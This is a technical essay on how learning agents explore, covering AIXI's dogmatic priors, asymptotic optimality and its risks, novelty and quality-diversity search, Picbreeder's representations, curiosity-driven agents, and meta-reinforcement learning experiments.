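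At the start, there is a 25% chance that the risky action already gives a reward. Trying it once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent must explore early. Suppose it tries the risky action again at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that the action will ever give one is now only 1 in 103. Another attempt is worth less than 0.46, and waiting doesn't help, so the agent takes the safe action from then on, and won't find out if the risky action starts giving rewards at step 200.

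Orseau's *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013) calls this behaviour suboptimal in a sense but "still the most rational one". AIXI earns less reward than it could if it knew the truth, but given its beliefs, every alternative looks worse.

Leike and Hutter show that the amount AIXI explores can depend almost entirely on the weights it initially gives its hypotheses. For any rule that a computer could follow, such as "always pull the left lever", they add a heavily weighted hypothesis that the world behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule but gives zero reward forever after the first violation. As long as AIXI obeys, this hypothesis makes exactly the same predictions as the others combined, so no evidence counts against it. If the threshold ε in their construction is set at 0.01, the hypothesis keeps a probability of 1/(1 + ε), or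 about 99%, and breaking the rule is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), just under 0.01. AIXI will therefore obey as long as it expects obedience to be worth more than 0.01.

Leike and Hutter call these weights a dogmatic prior. With the wrong prior, AIXI can keep predicting only every third bit of a sequence correctly for as long as it runs, though guessing would get half of them right. But in a prediction task of this kind, the threat of endless punishment doesn't deter an agent that maximizes only its next reward. A Bayesian agent also learns to act optimally in a class of environments where it can always get back to where it was, provided that it looks further and further ahead over time.

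Two agents can thus have the same goal and unlimited reasoning power, yet one may explore widely while the other never explores. Leike and Hutter regard dogmatic priors as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural prior. Their result also affects the definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Scoring agents by this definition requires assigning weights to the environments, and with some weights an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum.

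*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reaffirms earlier results that a bad prior can prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, and that adding an exploration component can reduce the problem. This component makes the agent explore more than its expected reward alone would justify.

### Agents built to keep exploring

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, propose two standards for how much exploration is enough. Both compare the reward the agent can expect from now on with what the best possible policy could get from the same position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero in every environment of a given class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over its lifetime shrinks to zero. The weak standard allows infinitely many serious mistakes as long as the share of the agent's time they take up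 shrinks to zero.

Both standards measure from wherever the agent is, because measuring from the start would be too demanding. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, repeats Hutter's example of two possible worlds. In one, the left door leads to a reward of 1 forever and the right door to 0 forever, and in the other the doors are swapped. The agent has to choose before it knows which world it is in, and either choice is disastrous in one of them. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter accepts that no universal agent can always catch up with one that knew its environment from the start.

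Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic agent can meet the strong standard in every deterministic computable environment, whatever computable discounting is used. Suppose that "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. An agent that meets the strong standard must at some point stop taking long runs of "down", because they lose too much reward. Consider a second world that is identical except that, after that point, a long enough run of "down" raises the reward for every later "down" to 1. The agent sees the same things in both worlds, so it acts the same way in both and never gets the higher reward.

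They then describe an agent that meets the weak standard under ordinary discounting. Most of the time, it acts as if the first hypothesis on its list that fits everything it has seen were true. At step t, with probability 1/t, it starts a burst of random actions. These bursts become rarer and longer. However, no computer could run this agent, and an agent that looks further ahead in proportion to its age may be unable to meet even the weak standard. In that case, a world's reward may come only after a run of bad actions as long as the agent's life so far, and testing for such worlds would take too much of the agent's time.

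Agents that randomise can meet the strong standard, so the impossibility proof of 2011 applies only to agents that don't. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores less and less but never stops altogether, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, describe a more selective agent called Inq, short for "inquisitive". Inq considers exploratory "expeditions" of every length and is more likely to start one if it expects to learn a lot, a method taken from agents rewarded for knowledge itself. It decides afresh at each step whether to continue, since committing to long expeditions would repeatedly ruin its prospects. Its probability of exploring goes to zero, and so does the gap between its performance and the best possible, provided that it doesn't become ever more farsighted.

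An agent can lose a lot of reward by exploring enough to meet a guarantee of this kind. Leike's thesis gives another example, a machine with one lever that gives a reward slightly below 1 and n others, one of which gives exactly 1 while the rest give nothing. Suppose the first lever gives 0.99 and there are 100 others. Over 100 pulls, an agent that maximises its expected reward stays with the first lever and loses 1 in total compared with an agent that knows the best lever. Thompson sampling, a popular method, picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true. It would try about 50 levers before finding the best one, and lose about 50 in total.

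Theorists use asymptotic optimality as a standard for agents, requiring them to succeed in every computable world, including those they consider extremely unlikely. An agent that only aims to maximize expected reward has no reason to meet this standard, so AIXI can fail it while still maximizing expected reward.

### The danger of trying everything

An agent that does meet the requirement risks more than wasted pulls, because some of the actions it has to try may destroy it. Much research on reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, as a player can by restarting a game. Cohen and colleagues (2020) drop this assumption and examine what happens to an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.

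The argument depends on one assumption about the real world, called No Heaven, which is that no course of action has a value approaching the maximum. A value that high would mean near-perfect rewards from then on, so the agent would have no reason to keep exploring.

Suppose a red button is always within reach, has never given a reward, and has a 1% chance of destroying the agent with each press. After 49 presses, there is still a computable world, identical to the real one so far, in which the fiftieth press brings the maximum reward forever. An agent that never presses again would fail in that world, so it would not be asymptotically optimal in every computable world. The same argument applies after every later press, so an agent that meets this standard must keep pressing for as long as it survives. Its chance of surviving 100 presses is about 37%, and of surviving 500 less than 1%.

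The theorem states that, for a strongly optimal agent, any event will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, there are no more recognisable opportunities to bring it about with even a small fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation because, they argue, an advanced agent in the real world could lose the power to destroy itself only by losing a great deal of other power too. A slightly weaker version of the theorem holds for weakly optimal agents.

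The proof assumes that the agent treats every computable world as possible. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to someone who is certain that the button only sets off a bomb, and they can leave it alone. The problem is harder to escape under more ordinary uncertainty, because many dangerous things might also be very useful. The theorem also gives no time limit. Even though an agent that explores very rarely is still doomed eventually, it might survive for longer than anyone cares about.

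Cohen and colleagues conclude that it seems reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it judges the risk too great. They also propose an agent named Mentee, which maximises expected reward but, as in Jiang and colleagues' offline collection, leaves the exploring to someone else, in this case a mentor such as a human. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help goes to zero. This guarantee also requires that the agent doesn't become ever more farsighted, and the agent is only as safe as its mentor.

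### Exploration that repays its cost and exploration without end

The agent in the first lever example stops exploring because it runs out of things to learn. In a different world, the same goal could keep it exploring forever. Suppose the known lever is permanent, but after every ten pulls the machine replaces the unknown lever with a new one, which again has a 40% chance of being good. The agent faces the ten-pull problem again with each new lever and gains an expected 1.7 by testing it, so it never stops testing levers.

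This endless exploration would not be open-ended in Hughes and colleagues' sense, because the levers would soon stop surprising an observer. But if new kinds of machines kept appearing, an agent with a fixed goal would have reason to study those too, as long as it expected to gain more from studying them than it gave up to do so.

A fixed goal gives an agent no reason to explore when the expected return is too small, unless the goal itself includes knowledge. The agent with γ below 1/3 leaves the unknown lever alone forever, while a curious person would pull it just to see. Someone could cite this agent to argue that open-ended exploration cannot be subordinate to a fixed utility function, but the disagreement is then about whether exploration must continue when it no longer serves the goal. If it must continue regardless of risk and effort, hardly any person explores in an open-ended way.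 A co-author of the 2020 paper wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never settle the question. He didn't jump, but he could still think about flying as much as he liked, because thinking about it carried little risk and took little effort. An agent that weighs risk and effort against expected gains has the same reason to consider many more ideas than it ever tests.

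## Search that ignores its target

The agent with two levers could calculate what a test was worth because it knew how likely the unknown lever was to be good. A searcher often doesn't know how likely an untested option is to be good. Suppose an engineer wants a neural network that will drive a small robot to the exit of a maze. Almost every network fails, and the engineer can't tell which failures would succeed after a few changes. The engineer would usually score each network by how close its robot gets to the exit, keep the highest scorers and vary them. On some problems, this method works worse than ignoring the target altogether.

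### Deception

Suppose a maze has a dead end separated from the exit only by a wall. One robot drives into the dead end and stops two metres from the exit. Another takes the first turn of the correct route, which leads away from the exit, and stops ten metres from it. A search that scores robots by their closeness to the exit keeps the first robot and discards the second, although the second has made more progress toward solving the maze. Evolutionary search researchers call such a score deceptive.

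In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) compare the problem to a woven finger trap, which tightens if you pull your fingers apart and loosens only if you push them together. They argue that the more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to write a score that rewards the steps that lead to it.

The problem is how the engineer scores progress, not the goal of reaching the exit. If the engineer measured distance along the corridors instead of in a straight line, the dead end would no longer score well. But to calculate that distance, the engineer would already have to know the route. Lehman and Stanley define a deceptive problem loosely, as one that a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't solve in a reasonable time, so hard problems are deceptive almost by definition.

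### How novelty search works

Novelty search rewards a network for doing something that earlier networks did not do. In the maze experiments, Lehman and Stanley described a robot's behaviour by the place where it stopped. The search repeats four steps:

1. Run each network in the population (250 of them in the mazes) and record where its robot stops.
2. Give each network x the novelty score ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where μ₁ to μₖ are the k behaviours most similar to x's, taken from the current population and an archive of earlier ones.
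3. Add the behaviour to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
4. Let the highest scorers reproduce, with small random changes.

In the mazes, "dist" is the squared distance between the places where two robots stop. With k = 3, a robot that stops 1 unit from each of its three nearest neighbours scores 1, and one that stops 10 units from each scores 100. A robot that gets stuck in a corner where many others have already stopped scores almost nothing. Behaviours stay in the archive after the networks that produced them have left the population, which makes the search less likely to return to places it has already explored. The program also checks whether any robot has reached the exit, but uses the result only to end the search.

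A method called NEAT starts with small networks and adds neurons and connections over the generations, so simple behaviours tend to come first. Once the search has found the simple ways of getting stuck, a robot has to avoid walls to end up anywhere new.

### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT with identical settings and three kinds of selection: for novelty, for closeness to the exit, and at random. They used a medium maze, a hard maze whose dead ends were more deceptive, and a version of the hard maze with two outer walls removed.

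| Maze | Runs per method | Solved with novelty | Solved with closeness | Solved with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard, walls removed | 100 | 5 | 2 | not reported |

In the medium maze, both main methods always succeeded, but novelty search tested about 18,000 networks on average and the search for closeness about 56,000. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness was no better than choosing parents at random. (A later passage in the paper gives it 4 successes instead of 3, which changes nothing.)

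Novelty search lost its advantage when the maze was no longer enclosed, since the difference between 5 and 2 successes is not statistically significant. The method needed the walls to limit the number of new behaviors, because a robot outside the maze can always find another empty spot to stop in without learning anything about corridors.

Novelty search also needed a sensible description of behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the exit, robots at opposite ends of the maze could count as the same, and the search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Other changes mattered less. Recording 200 positions along the robot's path instead of one did no noticeable harm. Dividing the maze into only 16 squares made the search about three times slower, but it still did far better than rewarding closeness to the exit.

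In a harder test, the networks controlled a simulated two-legged robot for 15 seconds. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for a search that rewarded distance. Novelty search could reward a robot for falling over in a new way. The distance-based search tends to discard a robot that swings its legs rhythmically but falls, even though that rhythm could be useful for walking.

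Lehman and Stanley do not claim that novelty search is better in general. It does not tend to refine a solution once it has found one, and they expect it to struggle where the range of possible behaviours is vast and not limited by constraints such as walls.

### Combining novelty with quality

Later methods, known as quality-diversity search, look for the best example of each of many kinds of behaviour. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, divides the space of behaviours into a grid and stores at most one network in each cell. It picks a stored network at random, varies it, runs the result and finds the cell that matches its behaviour. It stores the new network there if the cell is empty or holds a network with a lower score.

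In a maze, each cell could be a patch of floor, and the score could be how quickly a robot reaches it. A fast robot in a dead end would then never displace a slow one on the real route, because they occupy different cells. The score is fixed, but the search uses it only to compare robots that do roughly the same thing.

POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley presented in 2019, also generates tasks. It starts with a simulated two-legged walker on easy ground and builds up a collection of pairs, each with an obstacle course and a walker training on it. It periodically alters existing courses to make new ones, rejects those that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and favors those unlike earlier courses. It also tests walkers on each other's courses and replaces a course's current walker if another does better.

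Some walkers mastered courses this way that walkers trained directly on those courses did not master. Yet every walker trained on the same sort of reward, for moving forward without falling. POET was open-ended because the courses kept changing, and only for as long as its course generator could produce new ones. The first version combined a few types of obstacle, such as gaps and stumps, and a 2020 successor generated terrain more flexibly.

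### Picbreeder and fractured representations

A more recent claim is that pursuing an objective affects a network's internal workings, even when the network reaches the objective. The evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by computing every pixel's colour from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. The visitor saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents, and got a new set of mutated offspring. Visitors could also publish a picture for others to continue from.

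The site gave visitors no target, so a visitor whose picture of an egg began to look like a teapot could decide to breed teapots. Most networks of this kind produce meaningless blobs, but visitors found thousands of interesting pictures, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) trained new networks by gradient descent to draw the same three pictures. Gradient descent got stuck on the original wiring, so they first rearranged each Picbreeder network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then gave this layout random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce every pixel of the picture. The resulting pictures looked practically identical to the originals.

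The researchers drew each internal unit's response to all the pixels as a picture, which showed how each network built up its image. In the Picbreeder skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and the later layers build on it. In the trained copy, most units show an irregular patchwork, and the two sides match only in the final output. When the researchers varied one weight at a time, changing certain weights in the Picbreeder network opened the mouth or made one eye wink, while such changes in the copy distorted the skull.

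Kumar and colleagues call the orderly kind a unified factored representation, in which the network stores each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They call the other kind a fractured entangled representation, and suspect that it makes a network worse at generalising, creating and continuing to learn. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) puts the hypothesis in causal terms: two networks can make the same predictions about everything observed so far but different predictions about what would happen after an intervention.

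The researchers also checked whether the copy had some order that looking at single units doesn't reveal. When they combined the units' responses mathematically to bring out the main patterns, the copy looked only slightly tidier. Changing the weights in random directions showed the same contrast. The unusual mix of mathematical functions in these networks didn't explain the result either, since networks of a standard type were just as disordered.

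The study is nevertheless small. It compares three pictures, each from one Picbreeder network, and relies mostly on looking at them. Each trained network learned a single picture, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on many skulls might learn to represent symmetry properly. Their evidence from language models is more indirect. GPT-3, a model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 could do both, which might mean that its arithmetic was better organised or just that it had seen more examples.

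Picbreeder differs from gradient descent in several ways besides having no target. Its networks started small and grew, and the skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like a skull. Woolley and Stanley partly separated these causes in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*. When they used NEAT to evolve networks towards Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, the networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. That suggests the target was part of the cause. But those runs also had no human breeders, who may have favoured parents whose offspring varied in appealing ways.

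### Follow-up experiments

If the disorder matters, it should affect what a network can learn next. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) retrained both kinds of network on one part of a picture, first to change it (for example, to open the skull's mouth) and then to change it back. They did this 30 times and measured the damage to the rest of the picture. The Picbreeder networks preserved the rest better in all four tests where the change suited their internal organisation. When the change was an X painted on one side of the skull, both kinds of network forgot badly.

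These tests favoured Picbreeder in one respect, because the researchers had made the four suitable targets by varying single weights in the Picbreeder networks. They therefore used an image-editing model to make two new versions of the skull. The Picbreeder network still forgot less in the end, although its advantage in pixel error took 26 to 67 rounds to appear. Not every target they tried worked equally well.

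The same study suggests that a network can get some of this benefit without an open-ended search. For one of the butterfly tests, the researchers added a penalty during the initial training that made units respond alike to mirror-image pixels. This reduced forgetting by 47%, while a penalty based on the wrong symmetry increased it. The method therefore requires knowing the right symmetry beforehand.

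Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, try to avoid that requirement. They train a second network to reconstruct the first network's internal activity, and penalise the first when that activity is hard to reconstruct. Regular patterns are easier to reconstruct, so the penalty favours regularity without anyone having to specify which kind. Butterfly networks trained this way are visibly more orderly inside.

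They also tested the method on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. A small network usually memorises its training problems long before it can solve new ones. With the added penalty, it learned to solve new ones in about a twelfth of the usual number of steps, comparing the median runs out of eight. The usual method already included a standard penalty on large weights.

Kumar and colleagues had hinted that good representations might require an open-ended search. The paper by Sheppard and colleagues, which Lehman and Stanley also co-authored, concludes that gradient descent may be able to find them with a suitable penalty. Both follow-ups used small networks, and neither shows that large language models have the same problem or would benefit from the same remedy. But they make it less likely that an objective must produce a disordered network. Whether it does seems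 to depend on the objective and on what accompanies it, such as a penalty.

### From search methods to minds

Even if a search does better without an objective, a capable mind can still have one. *Abandoning Objectives* ends with a line that seems to suggest otherwise: "To achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them." But this is advice about how to achieve goals. The engineer who uses novelty search still wants a robot that reaches the exit, and chose the method because it finds such a robot more often than a search guided by the objective. An agent whose only final goal is to escape the maze could run a novelty search for the same reason.

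Novelty search also has an objective. The score for stopping in a given corner falls as the archive fills up, but the rule for calculating it never changes. People chose that rule and defined what counts as a behaviour. That definition made the difference between 39 successes and 11 in the hard maze.

Picbreeder had no such formula. It relied on human visitors, who could recognise a face in a blob and see that it was worth keeping. Whatever open-endedness the site had came largely from them, so we can't learn from it whether a mind with a fixed goal could have made the same choices. Earle and colleagues (2026) have rebuilt the site with AI agents as the breeders, to see whether the agents can match what people found.

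The objective of a search is also different from the goals of what it produces. Lehman and Stanley's robots had sensors that showed the direction of the exit, and the successful ones typically drove straight through the maze to it. One could test whether such a robot was seeking the exit by moving the exit and seeing where the robot went. Velez and Clune (2014) ran a related test in *Novelty search creates robots with general skills for exploration*. They moved robots that had solved the hard maze into a new maze, measured how much of it the robots covered compared with robots from other kinds of search, and concluded that novelty search had produced general exploration skills.

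A search without a target can produce agents that have goals, as natural evolution did. Evolution has no final target in Lehman and Stanley's sense, yet it produced animals that hunt and people who spend decades on a single problem.

The maze results count against an agent that only takes steps that bring it visibly closer to its goal, because it would drive into the dead end and stay there. But a fixed goal doesn't require this behaviour. An agent that can plan will drive away from the exit if it believes the corridor eventually leads there.

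Stepping stones that nobody can recognise in advance are harder for such an agent to handle. A Picbreeder visitor could keep a picture just because she liked it, but an agent whose only goal was making paperclips would need to expect the picture to be useful, and might have no basis for expecting that. It could still reason that odd discoveries sometimes prove useful and that keeping them takes few resources. As with the levers, a small chance is enough if the agent has plenty of time. But it would have to estimate that chance, and if its estimate was too low, it would discard things a curious person would keep.

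### Writing discovery as an objective

A designer could make discovery the goal instead of hoping that curiosity will serve some other goal. The hard part is deciding what to reward. An agent rewarded for events it fails to predict may stay in front of a television showing random static, because it can never predict the next dot.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding compression progress. The agent keeps a record h of everything it has observed and a program that compresses the record. Whenever it improves the program, its reward is

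C_old(h) − C_new(h),

where C is the number of bits needed to store the record with the old or the new program. Suppose the agent has seen a thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1. Before it notices the pattern it needs 1,000 bits to store them, and afterwards perhaps 20, so it earns 980. Another thousand digits of the same kind earn almost nothing. A thousand random digits take up about 1,000 bits both before and after, so static earns nothing either.

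This is close to Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, because the agent is rewarded only for things that are both new to it and learnable. The rule stays fixed, but the things that satisfy it keep changing. In practice, the reward depends on the compressor, which can't distinguish a pattern that is too complicated for it from noise, so the agent may abandon a subject it could have understood with more preparation. Kumar and colleagues add that the shortest description of a skull need not represent the jaw separately, even though imagining the skull with its mouth open requires this.

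Knowledge-seeking agents approach the problem through probability. They weigh many hypotheses about their environment, as AIXI does, but receive no other reward. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes two versions. Laurent Orseau's entropy-seeking agent maximises the expected improbability of what it will observe, as judged by its own predictions. The information-seeking agent, which Orseau designed with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, maximises the expected change in its beliefs about which hypothesis is true. For a single observation, the second quantity is

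H(observation) − Σ w(ν) H(observation | ν),

where H measures uncertainty in bits and w(ν) is the weight of hypothesis ν. The first term is what the entropy-seeker maximises. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew which hypothesis was true, and subtracting it removes the noise.

Each agent can either pull the lever, which has a 40% chance of always returning 1 and otherwise always returns 0, or toss a coin it knows is fair. The first pull is worth 0.97 bits to either agent because it reveals which kind of lever this is. A coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty whichever hypothesis is true, so the agent learns nothing from it. The entropy-seeker therefore always tosses the coin, while the information-seeker pulls the lever.

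In a deterministic environment, the second term is zero, so the two agents have the same objective. Both are then strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable deterministic environment. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, agents of this kind do not have to balance exploration against exploitation. Their only reward is what they learn, so they lose no reward by exploring.

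The information-seeker is a counterexample to the claim that exploration for its own sake cannot be subordinate to a fixed utility function. Someone like Deutsch could object that it is not free to lose interest in information, but that objection is to its final goal, not to any failure to explore. A more practical limit is that it can run out of things to learn. After pulling the lever once, it has no preference between the lever and the coin.

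## What happens when a learner is trained on a fixed reward

The information-seeker explores because its designers made information its goal. Most engineers reward something else, such as reaching an exit, and want the agent to explore only as much as it needs to earn that reward. Experiments in meta-reinforcement learning test whether training on such a reward can produce an agent that explores without being programmed to.

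### Reward over several episodes

Suppose the outer loop draws each task M with probability p(M), and the agent attempts it for n episodes, keeping its memory until a new task begins. The outer loop then adjusts the agent's parameters θ to raise

J(θ) = E over M ~ p of [ E(G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ | M, θ) ],

where Gᵢ is the total reward in episode i, often with a discount for later rewards. The inner expectation averages over what might happen when the agent attempts M, and the outer one averages over tasks.

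Training credits an action with the reward that follows it, here including reward in later episodes. Suppose a maze agent takes 30 extra steps in the first episode to try an unfamiliar corridor, but finds a shortcut that saves 20 steps in each of the next four. The detour saves 50 steps overall, so training makes such detours more likely. If only G₁ counted, training would discourage them. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore calls the need to explore implicit in the objective.

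The two-lever machine shows how this works without explicit reasoning about information. Over 1,000 machines with two pulls on each, an agent that always pulls the known lever earns 1,000 in total, while one that starts by testing the unknown lever earns about 1,100. The outer loop compares only these totals, so it favours the agent that experiments.

### Learned exploration in small tasks

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trained a recurrent network on this objective. The name refers to a slow reinforcement-learning algorithm training a network that then works as a fast one. Some of the tasks were slot machines with 5, 10 or 50 levers, each paying 1 with its own randomly chosen probability. With ten levers and 100 pulls, the network won 83.5 on average, compared with 49.9 for random choices and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method derived mathematically for such problems.

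With 50 levers and 500 pulls, the network won 438.9, while the Gittins index won 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to copy the choices of the Gittins index, and it matched the index's results. The network could therefore represent a better strategy than the one the outer loop had found.

They also trained agents to find a target in small 3D mazes, with two episodes per maze. In new mazes, the best agent's successful routes averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. Occasionally it forgot where the target was and searched for it again. Performance varied greatly between training runs that differed only in their random starting weights.

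Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why such training should produce something close to ideal reasoning under uncertainty. The outer loop draws a task but doesn't tell the agent which one. Write τ for the sequence of observations in an attempt and ℓ(π, τ) for the loss of a strategy π on that sequence. Training minimises

Σ p(M) Σ P(τ | M) ℓ(π, τ),

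where the sums run over tasks and sequences. The strategy sees only τ, so to do well it must weigh the tasks by how probable they are given the observations so far. Bayes' rule gives those probabilities.

Suppose the tasks are coins, and a coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After h heads in t tosses, the best estimate of the chance of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(t + 2), which is 4/5 after three heads in three tosses. Ortega and colleagues trained a small network on such coins without giving it the formula. When they plotted the network's memory states, they found a pattern much like a grid of head and tail counts, which are the only inputs to the formula.

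Unlike a coin predictor, an agent that acts can choose what to observe. For such an agent, the same argument leads to the Bayes-adaptive formula, so perfect training would produce an agent that explores exactly as much as it needs to maximize its expected reward.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four versions of a machine with two levers, choosing tasks for which they could calculate the best strategy. Over 20 steps, the trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal agents. The researchers also learned a mapping from each network's memory to the ideal agent's beliefs. The ideal agent could reproduce the network's outputs from the mapped states, but the reverse didn't always work, probably because the network stored unnecessary detail, such as the order of heads and tails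 in a series of coin tosses.

A match between memory states is weak evidence by itself, since on the lever tasks the researchers could map the states of even untrained networks quite well. The match in behaviour is stronger evidence, but it holds only where the network can represent the best strategy and training finds it. Mikulik and colleagues warn that either condition may fail in more complex tasks.

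A perfectly trained agent would also give up where the ideal agent does. If it trained on the noisy levers described earlier, it would abandon a good lever after two early failures. The agent's starting beliefs come from the designers' collection of tasks, so if the exit was in the left half of every training maze, it would have little reason to look on the right. Ortega and colleagues describe the best strategy as "tailored specifically to the given task distribution".

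### Larger task spaces and learned learning rules

DeepMind's AdA (2023) applied the same approach to billions of task variants in a simulated 3D world. Developers built these variants by repurposing a commercial game engine. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls this effort a rare exception in a field that mostly studies toy problems. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) says AdA showed that a suitable sequence of training tasks can produce human-like adaptation to complex new tasks.

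AdA's developers also noted that the agent always maximised its reward in the current episode. Such an agent can still search for something within an episode. But Norman and Clune suspect it would struggle in tasks where it had to give up reward in one episode to earn more in later ones, though they did not test this.

In these systems, people wrote the rule that the outer loop uses to update the network. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a system that learns the update rule instead. A population of agents learns in many environments, using a shared rule to update their behaviour and predictions, and an outer process adjusts the rule so that agents using it earn more reward. The resulting rule beat existing hand-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games and also did well on tests that the researchers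 had not used to find it.

The learning rule changed while the criterion for judging it stayed the same. This is evidence that a fixed objective does not limit a system to learning methods its designers already know. The researchers still chose the environments and what counted as reward in each.

### Three conditions for exploration

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tried to find out what an agent needs in order to explore if training only rewards exploitation. They proposed three conditions:

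- Recurring structure: the task repeats, so that what the agent learns early remains useful.
- Memory: the agent can keep and use what happened in earlier episodes.
- Long-horizon credit: training links an action to reward in later episodes.

Their agent was a pretrained language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. During testing, it always took the action with the highest estimate. One kind of task was a machine with three levers. The other was a small grid representing a frozen lake, where the agent had to reach a goal without falling into a hole and received a reward of 1/t for getting there in t steps. Each machine or grid lasted 30 episodes on average before a new one replaced it.

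Rentschler and Roberts then weakened one condition at a time. In the table below, 0 is the score of random actions and 1 is the score of an agent that knows the best policy. Memory is in tokens, the units in which the model reads its record.

| Version | Three levers | Frozen lake |
|---|---|---|
| 30 episodes per task, 1,024 tokens, credit from later episodes | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 episodes per task | 0.509 | 0.441 |
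| 3 episodes per task | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 episode per task | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32 tokens | −0.052 | not reported |
| No credit from later episodes | about the same | 0.408 |

Thompson sampling, which acts on a randomly drawn hypothesis, scored 0.614 on the levers with 30 episodes per task. The trained agent did better when it had enough episodes per task and enough memory. With one episode per task, it did no better than chance because it had no later episode to use what it had learned. Reducing its memory hurt its performance sooner on the lake, where a single episode takes up more of the record.

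Removing long-horizon credit had a less predictable effect. On the lake, the score fell from 0.670 to 0.408, still well above chance. On the levers, the score did not fall appreciably, even though training no longer gave the agent credit for what a pull might reveal.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the model behaves as if it were doing Thompson sampling. Its estimates of each lever's average payoff may vary with incidental details of its record, as if it drew them at random from the plausible payoffs. Picking the highest estimate would then sometimes lead it to an uncertain lever, whereas a network with precise estimates would stick with whichever lever looked best. As the model gathered evidence, its estimates would vary less and its choices would settle down. Its choices did vary at first and then become more consistent, but Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge that they have not established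 the mechanism.

Simple lever problems may also require little deliberate exploration. In experiments by Duan and colleagues, a rule that always pulled the lever with the best record so far won 74.8 in 100 pulls on a five-lever machine, while their trained network won 78.7. A high score on three levers is therefore only indirect evidence that an agent seeks information.

The lake gives more direct evidence. Over ten trials on one grid, the agent spent about 9% of its steps in holes during the first three episodes but 0.2% from the eighth episode on, and it also reached the goal more often. But in some trials it never found the goal, and in others it reached the goal early by luck and stopped looking for anything better.

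The agent's training data came entirely from random actions, so it could learn what every action leads to, including actions it wouldn't have chosen itself. The shopping assistant that only visits Amazon doesn't have this advantage. The study therefore shows that a fixed reward can teach an agent to explore new tasks when other people's random exploration provides the training data.

### Rewarding the best of several tries

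An agent can also learn to vary its choices without remembering earlier attempts, if its score counts only the best of them. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, call this objective ReMax. Let μ be the list of payoffs of the available actions, which the agent doesn't know exactly. The agent draws M actions A₁ to A_M from the same policy π, and its score is

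J(π) = E over μ of [ E(the largest of μ_A₁, …, μ_A_M) ].

In one of their examples there are two levers, and exactly one of them pays 1. It is the right lever with probability 0.75. If the agent picks the right lever with probability p on each draw, its score is

0.75 × (1 − (1 − p)ᴹ) + 0.25 × (1 − pᴹ).

With one draw, the best choice is p = 1, for a score of 0.75. With two draws, the best p is 0.75 and the score rises to about 0.81. With three, the best p is about 0.63. Drawing the right-hand lever again can't improve the maximum, so the agent does better by sometimes trying the left one. Once the agent knows which lever pays, p = 1 is best for any number of draws, and the agent stops varying its choice.

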